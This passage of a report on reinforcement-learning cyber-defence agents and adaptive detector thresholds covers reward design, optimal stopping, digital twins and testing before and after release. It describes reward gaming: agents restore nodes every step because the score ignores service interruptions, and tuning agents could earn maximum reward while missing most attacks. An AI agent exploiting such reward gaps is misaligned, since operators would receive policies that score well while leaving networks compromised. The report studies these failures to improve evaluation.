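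| Reward | Average number of compromised nodes | Average in the worst 5% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 |
| Complex dense negative | 6.21 | 6.52 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 6.60 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 |

One published figure behind this table must be wrong. The breakdown by network size lists an average of 8.73 compromised nodes with the complex dense reward in a network that has only five nodes. The error is probably in the breakdown, because the overall average of 6.21 would fit a value of about 1.65 for that network.

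The sparse negative reward did worst because an agent receives the maximum of 0 as long as one node stays clean, so it has no reason to save the others. As the agent improves, complete compromise also becomes rarer, which leaves it less feedback to learn from. When the attacker moved first, agents with this reward earned an average of 0.0 with 9.3 nodes compromised in networks that averaged 17.4 nodes. An agent tuning a detector could do just as badly if it lost a point only in hours when the detector missed every attack, since catching one attack an hour would earn the maximum.

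The dense negative reward failed for a different reason. When the attacker moves first, a defender that immediately restores every compromised node leaves none compromised at the end of the step, which earns the maximum under both the dense negative and the sparse positive reward. In the 50-node network, all 25 agents trained with the sparse positive reward learned an optimal policy, and none of the 25 trained with the dense negative reward did. Both rewards favour the same behaviour here, so the difference comes from training rather than from the designer's objective.

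The optimal policy in this setting is crude. Agents trained with either of the two best reward functions restored a node in all 100 steps of an episode, and a fixed rule that always restores the entry node would presumably score the same. Constant restoring would interrupt service on a real network, but the ground-truth score doesn't count interruptions. Agents trained with the complex dense reward, which penalizes restoring, restored a node 81 times.

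A tuning agent with an equally simple reward would exploit the same omission. Suppose it earns +1 for every hour without a missed attack. At a threshold of 0.70, the detector in the example misses about 30 attacks an hour, so the agent would almost never earn the point. It would earn the point in about 41% of hours at 0.60 and about 92% at 0.55, but at 0.55 the detector would also raise about 67,000 false alarms an hour. The reward would also have to require a manageable number of alerts.

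Random turn order made the task much harder. With 50 nodes, agents trained with the sparse positive-negative reward averaged 18.04 compromised nodes, and those trained with the complex dense reward averaged 31.44. The first average may not describe any single agent well, because the best of the 25 had only 0.94 compromised nodes. If the agents fell into two groups, one near 1 and the other near 30, about ten of the 25 learned a good policy, and an operator who trained only one agent would more likely get a bad one. The best agent trained with the complex dense reward still had 27.34 compromised nodes, so choosing the best of 25 would not have produced a good policy with that reward.

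### A better average with a worse tail

The advantage of sparse rewards is less clear in MiniCAGE, the more realistic gym. MiniCAGE is a faster version of CAGE-2, with 13 machines divided among user, enterprise and operational subnets. The defender has 145 possible actions. The attacker knows part of the network in advance and takes the shortest route to the operational server, the machine the defender most needs to protect.

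Bates and colleagues compared two sparse rewards with the dense reward that comes with CAGE-2. The sparse positive reward gives +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is confined to the user subnet. The sparse positive-negative reward also subtracts 1 when the attacker disrupts the operational server, called an impact in the gym.

| Measure | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Standard CAGE-2 reward |
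|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of compromised machines | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Average in the worst 5% of episodes | 3.11 | 2.93 | 2.02 |
| Impacts on the operational server per episode | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Privileged accesses to the operational server per episode | 0.33 | 3.94 | 8.12 |
| Privileged accesses to enterprise machines per episode | 1.31 | 2.72 | 21.80 |
| Privileged accesses to user machines per episode | 20.64 | 22.16 | 4.20 |
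| Restores per episode | 66 | 75 | 86 |

The sparse positive reward has the best average, but its 95% confidence interval (1.24 to 1.34) slightly overlaps that of the standard reward (1.31 to 1.51). Its worst episodes are clearly worse than those of the standard reward, and it allows about nine times as many impacts.

The average over the worst cases is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). For a measure X where higher is worse, and a chosen share α of cases,

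CVaR = average of X over the worst α of cases

CVaR matters for tuning because a good average can hide rare but severe failures. Suppose one policy misses 40 attacks every day, while another misses 10 on 95 days out of 100 and 500 on the other five. The second policy has the better average, 34.5 misses a day, but its CVaR at 5% is 500, compared with 40 for the first.

Bates and colleagues consider the sparse positive policy better aligned with a defender's goals because it keeps the attacker mostly on user machines, which have the fewest privileges. It also restored machines less often, although its reward didn't penalize restoring. But the operator may care most about impacts. Per episode, the policy trained with the standard reward had 0.25 fewer impacts but about 28 more privileged accesses to enterprise machines and the operational server, so an operator who thinks one impact is worse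 than about 113 such accesses should prefer the standard reward.

Penalizing impacts didn't reduce them either. Agents with the sparse positive-negative reward lost a point for each impact and still averaged 2.56 impacts per episode, more than the agents whose reward didn't depend on impacts. Bates and colleagues suggest that the sparsely rewarded agents may have explored too little and that better training settings could help, but they didn't test this.

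Dense rewards also gave better results in some Yawning Titan experiments. *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), an earlier and smaller version of the study, compared the sparse positive and dense negative rewards when the defender moved first and had no decoys. In networks of 10, 20 and 50 nodes, agents trained with the dense reward left 1.76, 2.88 and 8.30 nodes compromised, while those trained with the sparse reward left 3.91, 6.98 and 12.68. Because the attacker moved last, the network could be entirely clean at the end of a step only if the attacker did nothing, which happened 10% of the time. Agents trained with the sparse reward therefore rarely earned it and learned little.

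The choice of algorithm also changed the ranking of the rewards. With deep Q-networks, a defender that moved first and could use decoys did best with the dense negative reward, at 0.77 compromised nodes, compared with 1.25 for sparse positive-negative and 2.12 for sparse positive. A sparse reward seems to work when the agent often reaches the rewarded situation during training. For a tuning agent, that would depend on how many hours of the archive contain an attack, and on how many of those hours the agent could complete without missing one.

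### Measuring whether training is repeatable

Bates and colleagues recommend reporting how much results vary between training runs, and 25 runs per setting is far more than the four or five common in this literature. One of their measures is nevertheless hard to interpret. They take each run's average reward R near the end of training, rescale it, and report the interquartile range (IQR), the width of the middle half:

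R′ = (R − μ) / σ

variability across runs = IQR of R′

If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across the runs, as the notation suggests, dividing by σ removes most of the information about how much the runs differ. Suppose 20 of 25 runs earn 100 and the other five fail and earn 0. The middle half of the runs all earn 100, so the measured variability is 0. If all 25 runs are instead spread evenly between 99 and 100, the measured variability is about 1.7, although every agent is good. When researchers know the optimum, the number of runs that reach an optimal policy is more informative.

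The paper's measure of stability during training gives values over 20 times higher for dense rewards in Yawning Titan, but part of that gap may come from differences in reward scale. The measure is defined using each agent's own reward. Agents with the dense negative reward averaged between about −490 and −1,030 per episode, and those with the sparse positive reward averaged between 25 and 100. The paper doesn't explain how it put these rewards on a common scale.

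In another experiment, adding the same constant to every reward had a large effect on training with a standard implementation of PPO, even though it doesn't change which policy is best in the fixed-length episodes used. The neural network that estimates future reward and the one that chooses actions shared a limit on how far they could change at each update. Shifting the rewards made the estimates so wrong that correcting them used up most of that limit, leaving little for the network that chooses actions. After Bates and colleagues gave each network its own limit and adjusted other settings, at least 23 of 25 agents reached the optimum for every constant they tried, in a ten-node network with a fixed turn order. Reward formulas that are equivalent on paper can therefore train very different tuning agents, depending on the software.

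*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* concludes in its lay summary that a substantial part of current evaluation practice overstates what agents can do. Its experiments support the narrower point that an agent's reward can look excellent while much of the network is compromised. The researchers trained their own agents and did not rescore published ones, so it is unknown how much other results are inflated.

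The paper acknowledges several limits. Unlike the simulated attackers, real ones don't take turns and may adapt. The ground-truth score uses information available only in a simulator, so it can guide training and evaluation but can't score a deployed agent. The experiments covered two algorithms and a few dense rewards. The paper also notes that each episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, which makes the sparse positive reward easy to find, and it doesn't claim that sparse rewards are always better.

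### When the best policy is a threshold

The agents in these gyms choose actions with neural networks. In MiniCAGE, a network with 52 inputs, two layers of 64 units and 145 outputs has about 17,000 weights, and nobody can tell what the agent will do by reading them. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2022) studies a defence problem whose best policy needs at most three learned numbers.

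Optimal stopping is the mathematics of deciding when to act as evidence accumulates. In this version, an intrusion has a 1% chance of starting at each 30-second step. The defender uses the numbers of severe alerts, warning alerts and login attempts to update b, its belief that an intrusion is under way. It can act a fixed number of times, in a fixed order. It first revokes user certificates, then blocks suspicious addresses, and finally closes the gateway to all outside traffic, which also ends the service for legitimate users.

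The reward explains why a threshold makes sense. With one action available, the defender earns 12.5 for acting during an intrusion, 1 for each step of normal service, and loses 10 for each step under intrusion. Waiting one more step earns 1 − 10b on average, and the defender can still act afterwards. Allowing for the 1% chance that an intrusion starts in the meantime, waiting pays as long as

1 − 10b + 0.125 · (1 − b) > 0

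which means b below about 11%. The best threshold can't be lower than that. It may be higher, because closing the gateway also gives up all later income from the service.

Hammar and Stadler prove that when only one action is available, some threshold on b, the defender's belief that an intrusion is under way, is optimal whatever the distribution of alerts. With several actions, the proof requires, roughly, that a higher alert count always be at least as strong a sign of an intrusion as a lower one. The defender then has one threshold for each number of actions left, and the thresholds rise as the actions run out. For example, it might revoke certificates at a belief of 40%, block addresses at 60% and close the gateway at 80%.

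An engineer can work out in advance what such a policy will do. In the earlier example of a belief update, two suspicious observations raised the belief from 1% to 9% and then to 50%, and a third would raise it to 91%. The defender revokes certificates after the second observation and blocks addresses after the third. An engineer who thinks either action comes too early only has to raise the threshold for that action.

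The learning algorithm finds the thresholds by moving all of them slightly in random directions, running one simulated episode with that change and one with the opposite change, and shifting towards whichever did better. It can settle on thresholds that are only locally best, so Hammar and Stadler ran it from several starting points. PPO also came close to the best policy, but took longer.

The proof depends on assumptions that a real attacker can break. The simulated attacker follows a predetermined sequence of actions whatever the defender does. A real attacker who knew the threshold could pause until the defender's belief that an intrusion is under way fell again. The proof's condition on alerts fails if an intruder disables logging, because fewer alerts would then be a sign of an attack. The belief also depends on expected alert counts, which Hammar and Stadler estimated from 21,000 steps,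 about a week of data, in a virtual copy of a network with 31 components. Anyone inspecting the policy has to inspect those estimates too, since a wrong estimate makes a sensible threshold trigger at the wrong time.

Separate policies were trained against a novice, an experienced and an expert attacker, with five random seeds each. The learned policies prevented nearly all intrusions and rarely acted too early, although early actions were more common against the two stealthier attackers. But each policy was tested only against the attacker it had trained against, and each evaluation in the virtual network had only five episodes. Even five successes out of five would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 45%.

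Two of the comparison policies were easy to beat. One acted on any alert. The other used Snort, a widely used intrusion detection program, and arbitrarily counted every 100 packets it dropped as one defensive action. Shiryaev's algorithm, a classical method for detecting changes, was harder to beat. Its single belief threshold was set to 0.75 after a search, and the learned thresholds outperformed the algorithm in simulation.

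The proof doesn't cover an agent that tunes the detector. It concerns a threshold on the defender's belief, and the detector that supplies the alerts keeps its settings. If a tuning agent raised the detector's threshold from 0.70 to 0.80, alerts in the running example would fall from about 2,300 to 770 per million flows, and the defender would mistake the drop for evidence that no intrusion was under way. To update the belief correctly, the defender would need a separate set of expected alert counts for every detector setting. A tuning agent can also reverse its decisions, so its task isn't a stopping problem. A designer can still use the threshold form by training a tuning policy that consists of a few readable thresholds on observable quantities.

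### Testing policies in a digital twin

*CSLE* extends this approach to more tasks and to attackers that adapt. The platform builds a digital twin, a virtual copy of a network that runs the same software and has simulated clients. Researchers record attacks in the twin, build a simpler mathematical model from the records, train the agent on the model, and then test the policy in the twin. Training on the model saves time because an action that takes minutes in the twin takes milliseconds in the model.

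The 2026 evaluation covers four tasks: controlling network traffic, moving machines between network zones, restoring compromised copies of a service, and adjusting the number of copies. It compares learned policies with two fixed policies, each used on the task it suits. One is the traffic-blocking rule mentioned earlier, with its belief threshold at 0.75, and the other restores a component whenever Snort raises an alert of at least medium priority. With five random seeds per experiment, the learned policies clearly outperformed both in the twin. The paper shows the rewards only as curves, so the exact gain isn't available.

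The traffic-control comparison is the closest of these experiments to threshold tuning. Against an attacker with a fixed strategy, the learned policy and the fixed rule use the same kind of belief but differ in their thresholds. However, the paper describes the fixed rule's threshold of 0.75 only as predefined. A search for the best fixed threshold under the same reward would show how much of the gain comes from having several thresholds and how much from comparing against a poorly chosen fixed one.

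The learned policies did slightly worse in the twin than in the model. A mathematical bound in the paper limits how far the two can differ for a given policy:

difference in total reward ≤ ε · γ · β / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest total error in the model's probabilities for the next state, β is the largest reward or penalty in one step, and γ is the discount factor. The experiments set γ to 0.99. If β is 1 and ε is only 0.01, the bound is then 99. The total reward can't exceed 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

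An experiment with the traffic-control task is more encouraging. The researchers deliberately gave the model wrong values for the probability that an intrusion starts, which was 1% per step in the twin. Small errors noticeably changed the model's predicted reward, but the resulting policies performed about equally well in the twin. A tuning policy could likewise be sound even if the simulator's forecast of its miss rate is wrong, but the operator shouldn't quote that forecast as a measurement. The experiment varied only one parameter, and an error in how attacks affect the alerts might do more damage, because the policy bases its belief on the alerts.

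The same twin supplied the data for the model and the final test, so the results show that policies can still work when moved from a simple model to running software, but not how they behave when live traffic differs from the twin's simulated clients. The researchers did not test the policies on a production network, for safety and operational reasons.

### Evidence from live networks

For *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2023), Lohn, Knack and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed experts inside and outside government. Their study indicated that, as of June 2023, nobody had deployed an autonomous cyber defence system operationally. This doesn't establish what organisations use now, and it concerns agents that take defensive action. Lohn and colleagues note that AI-assisted intrusion detection was already in use, but a detector that uses machine learning doesn't necessarily have an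 agent adjusting its threshold.

They list requirements for systems that people could trust in real use. A tuning agent can meet some of them fairly easily. Its decisions are simple to log, because each one is a setting and a time, and an operator can overrule it by fixing the threshold. Transferability is harder, because the agent has to work on a network that differs from the one it trained on, and only results from such networks can show that it does.

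The published tests of the three tuning agents described earlier, by Gu and colleagues, Yang and colleagues (ADT) and Yar and colleagues (ASTRO), don't provide evidence that learned security policies behave as intended. All of them used recorded data with known labels, and each agent's designers ran its tests. None measured how the agent performed when analysts had to supply the labels, or whether it helped analysts find more attacks.

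Several of the studies of agents that restore and block machines share authors, so they are not fully independent. Kim Hammar worked on the optimal-stopping study, *CSLE* and the research described in the previous section on replanning from a model. Hicks and Mavroudis co-wrote the reward study and the earlier ablation study of agents defending a simulated factory. Agreement between studies from the same group is weaker evidence than the same result from an outside team. Both groups have published their code, so other researchers can repeat the experiments.

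## How can a tuning policy be tested before and after it is switched on?

No published test shows how a tuning agent performs when analysts have to supply the labels, so an operator needs to test a policy on the network it will protect. It makes sense to test on stored data first, because this puts nothing at risk, and to let the policy control live alerts only after it passes.

### Replaying stored scores

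If the system stores the anomaly score of every flow, including those that raised no alert, the operator can calculate exactly which alerts any threshold policy would have raised. A program replays the log, gives the policy the inputs it would have had at each decision, and counts the scores above the threshold the policy chooses. A log of a million flows an hour takes up about 140 gigabytes a year, at 16 bytes per flow for the score, time and identifier.

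Logs from one policy usually contain little information about actions that policy never took. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) describes an exception. If outside inputs don't depend on the agent's actions, and the effects of each action are known, operators can replay recorded inputs to evaluate any policy. Threshold tuning qualifies as long as the threshold affects neither the traffic nor the scores. The estimate is still noisy because future traffic will differ from the recording.

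Some systems, such as SPOT, break the condition. SPOT leaves values above its threshold out of its model, so changing the threshold changes the later model. If a detector learns in this way, or if the agent controls a sensitivity setting, the operator has to store the features and run the detector again. If the agent's state includes the length of the alert queue, the replay also needs a model of how fast analysts close alerts.

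The log contains verdicts only for flows that raised an alert at the time. Suppose the threshold was 0.70. If the new policy would have used 0.80, all its alerts already have verdicts, and the operator can count the confirmed attacks it would have missed. If it would have used 0.60, replay shows about 21,400 extra alerts, but these have no verdicts, so the operator can't tell that 29 of them are attacks. Replay also doesn't show attacks that every threshold in the comparison would have missed.

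Replay also can't show how people would have reacted. An attacker might have slowed down after noticing a lower threshold, and analysts with ten times as many alerts might have closed real attacks as false alarms.

### Baselines the policy has to beat

The operator should tune each baseline on the same earlier data as the agent, then compare the agent and the baselines on later data, scoring all of them with the same penalties for misses and false alarms.

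| Baseline | What it means if the policy does no better |
|---|---|
| Best fixed threshold | Conditions vary too little to need an agent, or the agent hasn't learned to use the variation |
| Best threshold for each hour of the week | The agent has at most learned a timetable |
| Quantile of recent scores | Following the general level of the scores is enough |
| SPOT or DSPOT | A statistical estimate of rare scores explains the gain |
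| Persistence rule, if the state includes labels | The agent may only be copying labels that somebody else supplied |

Yar and colleagues report that their agent's threshold achieved higher precision and a higher detection rate than static thresholds. But the agent's threshold is also static after training, so the gain can only show that the thresholds it was compared with were poorly chosen.

A test is more useful if it includes more than one statistical rule. In *Methodologies to Enhance anomaly-based Network Intrusion Detection*, Liao compared three ways to set the threshold for the Kitsune detector on recordings of eight attacks. The quantile rule gave the most consistent results, but a rule based on the mean and standard deviation could do better when attacks were extremely rare.

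Of the 66 papers that McFadden and colleagues reviewed, eight gave neither a theoretical argument nor experimental evidence for using deep reinforcement learning instead of a simpler method. Fifteen didn't clearly separate what the agent had learned from the advantages its environment gave it.

### How much a poor threshold can distort a comparison

In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that analyse a provenance graph, a record of which programs started other programs, opened files or made connections. Their main data come from an exercise run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They compared three existing learned systems and their own model, Theseus, with an allowlist that flags any program whose name or path did not appear in the training data.

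For each learned system, the threshold was set at the highest score of any benign process in a validation period, and the test period was kept separate. This avoids tuning on the test data, but one unusual benign process can determine the threshold, and extending the validation period can raise the threshold but not lower it.

On the Theia dataset, Theseus had an average F1 of 0.251 over five training runs, slightly below the allowlist's 0.273. When Guerra and colleagues multiplied Theseus's threshold by 0.6, the F1 rose to 0.623, while the false-alarm rate rose only from 0.01% to 0.03%. A tuning agent could therefore more than double the F1 just by finding this lower constant. However, the factor of 0.6 comes from results on the test period, so an operator could not have known it in advance.

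Even with lower thresholds, the learned systems found few attack processes on two of the other three datasets. Guerra and colleagues suggest that missing information is part of the reason, since 87% of the descriptive fields in Theia are filled in, compared with 24% to 53% in the others. The allowlist also had the highest F1 on all four datasets at the original thresholds, so good results on these data are weak evidence for a complicated model.

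An evaluation should compare the tuning policy with every fixed threshold, not just one. If the policy's advantage disappears when the fixed threshold changes by a few hundredths, the policy has mainly corrected a bad default.

### Later data, realistic prevalence and repeated training

A random split can put flows from the same attack into both the training and the test data. Rushendra and colleagues also criticise such splits because live traffic changes over time. As with feature selection, the team should split the data by time instead. For example, it could train on the first three of five months, choose settings on the fourth and test once on the fifth. The same types of attack may still appear on both sides of a split by time, so it is also useful to leave one type out of training and test on it, as Rushendra and colleagues do.

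The test data should have the same prevalence of attacks as the live network, or the team should reweight the results, because precision depends heavily on prevalence.

Rushendra and colleagues measure alerts per million flows, which shows how much work a detector creates for analysts. Their supervised models detected up to 98.39% of attacks but raised up to 44,845 alerts per million flows, while their agent detected 91.40% with 1,031 alerts. A supervised model with a higher threshold would also raise fewer alerts, so these figures alone don't show that the agent is better. A fair comparison would set both to raise the same number of alerts and compare the share of attacks each detects.

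McFadden and colleagues found that 38 of the 66 papers didn't discuss repeated training runs. They recommend at least five runs and encourage 20 or 50. If every run succeeds, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% after five runs, 14% after 20 and 6% after 50, at 95% confidence.

The operator installs only one of these policies and has to test it in full. The other runs show how likely the next retraining is to fail. The report on the installed policy should include its worst days as well as its average, since a policy can save work on most days and fail during a software update.

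### Counting misses with injected attacks

Random inspection finds too few missed attacks to measure a miss rate precisely, so the security team has to inject known attacks. The number of injected attacks needed depends on the miss rate the team wants to rule out.

If the true miss rate is m, the probability that a detector catches all of n independent attacks is (1 − m)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, this probability must be at most 5% when m is 1%:

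0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299

The team therefore needs 299 injected attacks with no misses. It can allow some misses if it injects more attacks, but it has to fix both numbers before the test. Otherwise it could keep adding attacks until the result looked good.

| Miss rate to rule out | Attacks needed with no miss | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 628 |
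| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 124 |

A good policy can still fail a test that requires it to catch all 299 attacks. It would pass about 22% of the time if its true miss rate were 0.5%, and about 74% of the time if the rate were 0.1%.

The attacks also have to be independent. Replaying one recording 299 times mostly tests whether the detector catches that recording, so the team should vary the tools, targets, speed and time of day.

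The result applies only to the types of attack injected, in the proportions used. At a threshold of 0.60, the detector in the example would pass the 299-attack test about three times in four if the attacks had a mean score of 0.85, but it misses 26.6% of the stealthier attack with a mean score of 0.65. If the team divides 300 attacks equally among five types and the detector catches them all, the test rules out only miss rates of about 5% or more for each type. Ruling out miss rates of 1% or more would take 299 attacks of each type.

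The team should also report a separate miss rate for each setting the policy uses. A daily average can hide an hour with a high miss rate, and an attacker who knew the routine could attack during that hour.

### Deciding whether to accept an updated model

After retraining, the operator must decide whether to replace the current version with the new one. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, studied this decision for intrusion detectors that label traffic. In their main experiments, they ran six scenarios (three public datasets, each with and without drift) with 30 random seeds per scenario.

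The study compared several rules for accepting a new model. One always installs it. The "point" rule labels 32 recent flows, half of them attacks, and installs the new model if it does at least as well on them as the old one. The "strict" rule is the same except that it rejects ties. A more cautious rule defers the decision and collects labels until the evidence favours installing or rejecting the new model.

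The table shows the change in balanced accuracy without drift, in percentage points, compared with never updating. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign flows that raise no alert. The current model had trained on 2,000 flows per class.

| Training flows per class for the new model | Rule | CICIDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | Always install | −1.70 | −0.65 | −0.24 |
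| 512 | Point | −0.73 | −0.47 | −0.12 |
| 512 | Strict | −0.03 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| 2,000 | Always install | +0.19 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

The strict rule prevented most of the loss when the new model had less training data than the old one. When both had the same amount, there was almost no loss to prevent. Matching the amount of training data required 2,976 more labels for each proposed update, while the check needed 32.

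Feature scaling mattered even more on ToN-IoT with drift and 512 flows per class. There, always installing the new model lowered balanced accuracy by 4.95 points when new models used the old model's preprocessing, but raised it by 1.03 points when each had its own. An operator who tests a new policy with the old model's scaler may therefore reject the policy for a loss that the scaler caused.

A cautious rule can also protect a model that no longer works. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues ran 13 tests on traffic in its original order, and always installing the new model never did worse overall than keeping the old one. In one test, the old model's balanced accuracy had fallen to 51.8%, barely better than guessing. Always updating added 35.3 points and the point rule added 27.6, but the rule that could defer added only 0.9.

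These results are a limited guide to tuning policies. Balanced accuracy does not measure workload. Per million flows, a gain of half a point could mean ten more detected attacks or 10,000 fewer false alarms. False-alarm rates in some drift scenarios were 27% to 31%, which Fernández-Barrios and colleagues say is unsuitable for live use. Finding the 16 attacks needed for a 32-flow check would take about 16,000 random inspections if 0.1% of flows were attacks. Starting from alerts cut the search by a factor of five to eight in their simulation.

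Two threshold policies are easier to compare than two detectors because they disagree only about flows that score between their thresholds. If the current policy uses 0.70 and the new one 0.80, the team needs to label only flows that score between those values. In the example, 15% of these flows are attacks, so a random sample of 32 would include about five. The team can then use the agreed exchange rate to weigh the attacks the new policy would miss against the false alarms it would avoid.

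### Shadow mode and staged release

In shadow mode, the policy receives live inputs and the system records its choices, but the current threshold stays in force. This tests whether inputs arrive on time, whether sensors fail and how the policy handles traffic that wasn't in the archive. The trial should include a month end and at least one software update.

When a policy that moves its threshold in steps is tested without its changes being applied, the system has to track the threshold the policy would have reached. Suppose the live threshold is 0.70 and the policy would raise it by 0.02 every hour. If the system gives the policy the live value each time, the log will show 0.72 for all of the first five hours, although the policy would have reached 0.80 by the fifth. The system also has to simulate the alert queue that those thresholds would have produced.

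At the end of the trial, the team can replay the same weeks from the archive and check that the policy makes the same decisions it made the first time. A difference suggests that the archive includes some input that wasn't available at the time, such as a verdict that arrived three days after the alert but carries the alert's date.

Shadow mode doesn't measure how analysts respond to the policy's alerts. To test that, the operator can let the policy control a small part of the network on randomly chosen days and use the fixed threshold there on the others. Analysts shouldn't know which is running. The comparison can include how long they take to close an alert and how often a second analyst disagrees with the verdict. If the results are good, the operator can gradually extend the policy to more of the network.

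### Logging, monitoring and rollback

To make every decision reproducible, the log should record the raw and scaled inputs, the threshold the policy proposed, the threshold the system applied, any rule that intervened, and the versions of the policy, scaler and detector. It should also include every anomaly score, the time of each verdict and a protected list of injected attacks.

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues advise operators to monitor a model after installing it and to be able to restore the old one, because an individual update can be bad even when updates are good on average. With a tuning policy, operators can return to the fixed fallback threshold described earlier.

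| Signal | Response | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs or mismatched versions | Return to the fixed threshold at once | Engineer on call |
| Four or more misses among 20 injected attacks in a day | Return at once | Detection engineer and the team that injects attacks |
| False-alarm rate on protected benign data outside its agreed range | Return at once | Detection engineer |
| Threshold at its ceiling for a whole day | Review the same day | An engineer who did not train the policy |
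| Intrusion discovered without an alert | Return at once and replay the period | Head of incident response |

The limit of four misses balances false triggers against delay. At a threshold of 0.70, where the miss rate is 3.0%, four or more misses among 20 attacks would occur by chance about once a year. If the threshold drifted to 0.80, where the miss rate is 26.6%, the rule would have an 82% chance of triggering on the first day and a 97% chance of triggering within two days.

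Returning to the fixed threshold doesn't catch attacks that the policy already missed. Since the system stores all scores, the team can apply the fixed threshold to the affected period and send the additional alerts to analysts, starting with the highest scores. The policy should stay off until a reviewer has found the cause, even if the numbers return to normal.

### An acceptance record for an imagined policy

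A hypothetical network carries a million flows a day, including 1,000 attacks with a mean score of 0.85. A three-hour backup accounts for a quarter of the flows and raises the mean benign score from 0.40 to 0.55. On one night in five, the backup starts three hours late, and 100,000 ordinary flows pass in its usual slot. The tuning policy chooses between two approved thresholds, 0.68 and 0.76, every ten minutes and takes ten minutes to recognise a backup. Each missed attack counts as much as 184 false alarms.

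| Rule | Threshold | False alarms a day | Misses a day | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed threshold | 0.72 | 11,600 | 52 | 21,200 |
| 99.2% quantile of recent scores | About 0.65, and 0.79 during backups | 7,100 | 65 | 19,000 |
| Timetable | 0.68, and 0.76 in the usual backup slot | 10,300 | 42 | 18,000 |
| Tuning policy | 0.68, and 0.76 after recognising a backup | 7,500 | 44 | 15,500 |

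These figures follow from the score distributions and assume that the quantile rule adjusts instantly. DSPOT with a well-fitted curve would do about as well as the quantile rule, because both keep the false-alarm rate nearly constant and so raise the threshold too far during backups. The state contains no labels, so there is no persistence rule to compare against. The test results below are invented to show what a record might look like.

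| Test | Requirement | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of 90 later days | Lower typical cost than every baseline | 15,500, compared with 18,000 for the timetable | Pass |
| Worst day, after a software update | No worse than the fixed threshold | 31,900, compared with 40,900 | Pass |
| 20 training runs | At least 18 within 5% of the installed policy's cost | 18; the other two never raised the threshold and cost 29,200 | Pass, but every retrained policy needs all tests |
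| 300 injected attacks at 0.68 | At most 8 misses, to rule out a miss rate of 5% | 5 misses | Pass |
| 300 injected attacks at 0.76 | At most 48 misses, to rule out 20% | 41 misses | Pass |
| 300 stealthier attacks at 0.68 | None set; for information | 194 misses | Not covered |
| 20 imitation backups from a workstation | Threshold stays at 0.68 | Rose to 0.76 three times | Fail |
| 35 days in shadow mode | Same decisions in a later replay | 12 of 5,040 differed because a traffic counter was late | Fail |

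The team fixes the first failure by adding a rule, outside the policy, that allows a threshold of 0.76 only while the backup server is sending data. It fixes the second by making the policy wait for the counter. It then repeats the replay, the imitation backups and the full 35 days, and finds no failures. An engineer who did not train the policy and the head of the analysts approve a staged release. Their approval expires after three months, or sooner if the detector changes. The team adds the stealthier attack to the list of threats that need another detector.
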